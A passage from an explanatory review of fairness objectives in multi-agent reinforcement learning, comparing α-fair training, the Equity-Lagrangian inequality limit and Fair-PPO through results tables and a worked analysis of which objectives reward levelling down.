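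The guarantee didn't lead to better results than those of the same team's earlier logarithmic method, which lacks one. In Harvest, the earlier method matched α-fair HATRPO on both measures and gathered more apples than α-fair HAPPO, though less equally. In Cleanup, it seemed better than both. These results all come from training curves. The curves' shaded bands show the highest and lowest values within a moving window, so they don't show how much the results vary between seeds.

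The proof also requires that agents can see the full state of the game and that rewards are positive, which excludes Harvest with fines. During training, the algorithm needs an estimate of every agent's expected return.

### Putting a limit on inequality

Instead of changing what counts as a good outcome, a designer can keep total return as the goal and set a limit on inequality. Nguyen and colleagues do this with their Equity-Lagrangian method. The limit applies to H/N, the normalized version of their Minimum Reallocation of Excess, and training maximizes

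total return − λ × (average H/N − limit).

λ works like a price on inequality. Every few episodes, the method changes it by

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (H/N − limit)),

where η is a step size. If the limit is 1, H/N is 3 and η is 0.1, λ rises by 0.2. It keeps rising while inequality is above the limit and falls when inequality is below it. If λ reaches zero, the agents train for total return alone. A central program has to collect every agent's outcome after each episode, but the agents can act on their own observations.

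Nguyen and colleagues added this limit to four existing training methods. The table gives their average results for the scheduling game, without and then with the limit. The last column, calculated from the average coefficient of variation, shows roughly how many of the four agents effectively share the server. SOTO's figures without the limit come from its generalized Gini version.

| Method | Server use | Lowest agent's utility | H | Effective number of agents |
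|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.00 → 0.03 | 17.58 → 10.46 | 1.3 → 2.0 |
| FEN | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 10.90 → 7.43 | 1.9 → 2.4 |
| SOTO | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 22.87 → 17.90 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| WQMIX | 0.35 → 0.78 | 0.06 → 0.03 | 0.05 → 9.08 | 3.8 → 2.0 |

With COMA, FEN and SOTO, H fell by a fifth to two fifths, and the server stayed about as busy as before. The groups were still far from equal: the agent with the least server time got at most 5% of it.

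With WQMIX, by contrast, H rose from almost nothing to 9.08 and the lowest agent's utility halved, although server use more than doubled. Nguyen and colleagues reasonably describe this as a move to a more productive regime. But the result doesn't fit their summary, where they say that the method reduced H by about 20% to 60% and raised the worst-off agent's outcome.

WQMIX's starting value is low partly because its output is low. H is in units of reward, so halving every return halves H. Agents that moved at random had an H of 0.06, nearly as low as WQMIX, and used the server only 16% of the time.

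### Narrowing gaps between groups

A penalty can also target the gap between two groups of agents. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, modify PPO, a widely used training algorithm that keeps each change to a policy small. Their version, Fair-PPO, subtracts a multiple of

p × |gap in average past returns| + q × |gap in average predicted returns|.

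Both gaps are between agents with and without a "sensitive attribute", such as an impairment. A central program calculates the penalty, so it needs every agent's returns, predictions and group membership.

One experiment used Allelopathic Harvest, in which some agents prefer red berries and others prefer blue ones. Agents can eat berries, ripen bushes or change a bush's colour, and berries of a given colour grow faster when more bushes have that colour. Half the agents with each preference can move only every second turn. La Malfa and colleagues trained groups with 25 combinations of p and q, including p = q = 0, which is ordinary PPO.

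Several combinations narrowed the gap between slow and fast agents. Smaller gaps generally came with lower average rewards, but the Gini coefficient for the whole population didn't rise. Agents in the most equal groups spent more of their time ripening bushes, which helps others, while those in less equal groups spent more time eating.

FEN had the smallest gap between slow and fast agents, but also the worst Gini coefficient and the lowest rewards. Its agents exhausted the supply of berries. The gap between groups can be small even when individual returns are very unequal, because it compares only the groups' averages. If two slow agents earn 0 and 20, and so do two fast agents, the gap is zero but E is 0.5.

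In a second experiment, three agents managed a simulated hospital, and the penalty applied to the gap between patients with and without impaired mobility:

| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap in rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, p = 0.25, q = 0.25 | 105.7 | 6.98 |
| Fair-PPO, p = 0.25, q = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, p = 0.5, q = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |
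| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 |

The smallest gap was 22% below ordinary PPO's, but the hospital treated 35% fewer patients. A milder penalty reduced the gap by 3% with almost no drop in patients treated, and another widened it slightly.

SOTO had a larger gap than any version of PPO in the table but treated more than twice as many patients. Impaired patients may therefore have been better off under SOTO, despite being further behind the others. Reporting the average reward for each group would show whether they were better off.

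### Which objectives reward levelling down

Suppose agent A has a return of 10 and agent B has 20. A can take an action that lowers B's return to 10 and gives A nothing. The table shows how this changes several of the quantities that agents can learn to maximize, all calculated from final returns:

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A's return with envy, α = 5 | −40 | 10 |
| A's return minus the gap | 0 | 10 |
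| E alone | 0.83 | 1 |
| Total × E | 25 | 20 |
| Wei and colleagues' utility for A, w = 0.3, ρ = 0.2 | 16.4 | 10 |
| Logarithmic objective for A, a = 0.7 | 4.40 | 3.91 |
| α-fair welfare, α = 1 | 5.30 | 4.61 |

The first three reward A for harming B. A group penalty like Fair-PPO's reduces to the second if A and B are each the only member of their group and the penalty has a weight of 1.

If all returns are positive, the other four always fall when one agent loses and nobody gains, so they never favour pure levelling down. They can still favour a change in which the richer agent loses more than the poorer one gains. At α = 1, for instance, raising A's return from 10 to 12 justifies lowering B's from 20 to as little as 16.7.

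If λ is high enough, a limit on inequality can reward lowering the highest return even when no other return rises. Suppose four agents have returns of (10, 10, 10, 40) and the tolerance band is 10% on either side of the mean. Lowering the top return to 30 reduces the total return by 10 points and H/N from 2.81 to 1.88. If λ is above about 10.7, the reduction in the penalty outweighs the lost points. Nguyen and colleagues recommend letting λ rise as high as 12 or 15, which is enough to reward this kind of waste. Such waste doesn't seem to have been a large problem in their scheduling game, where server use fell by at most three percentage points.

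Designers can also remove the means of levelling down. Without a beam or button, an envious agent can narrow a gap only by earning more or by taking apples that others would have eaten. In Harvest, however, this change would also remove the fines that made envy useful.

### Judging a method by the index it optimized

When researchers train agents on an index and then report that it improved, they have shown that the training worked. They need a different measure to tell whether the outcome is more equal in other respects.

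| Method | What training targets | What else the researchers report |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | gaps in recent rewards | total return, sustainability, E in Cleanup |
| α-fair training | α-fair welfare | apples eaten, Gini |
| Equity-Lagrangian | total return, with a limit on H/N | coefficient of variation, lowest and highest utility |
| Fair-PPO | reward, minus the gap between groups | Gini, average reward or patients treated |

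The α-fair results are fairly convincing on this point because the Gini coefficient isn't part of the objective. The two are related, since both favour equal returns, but the objective uses expected returns. Agents that take turns dominating episodes could therefore have high welfare and a high Gini coefficient in every episode.

Nguyen and colleagues base their main claims for the Equity-Lagrangian method on H, the index they constrain. A second index is especially important here because H can be zero even when half the agents get nothing, as in the earlier example of (2, 2, 0, 0). The coefficient of variation for that list is 1, so it would reveal the inequality. In the scheduling game, the coefficient of variation fell along with H for COMA, FEN and SOTO, which is better evidence of greater equality than the fall in H alone.

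Researchers also need to calculate equality from the game's own rewards, before any penalties or sharing are applied. Otherwise a training method can raise E just by changing the numbers used to calculate it, as in Wei and colleagues' experiment with averaged rewards.
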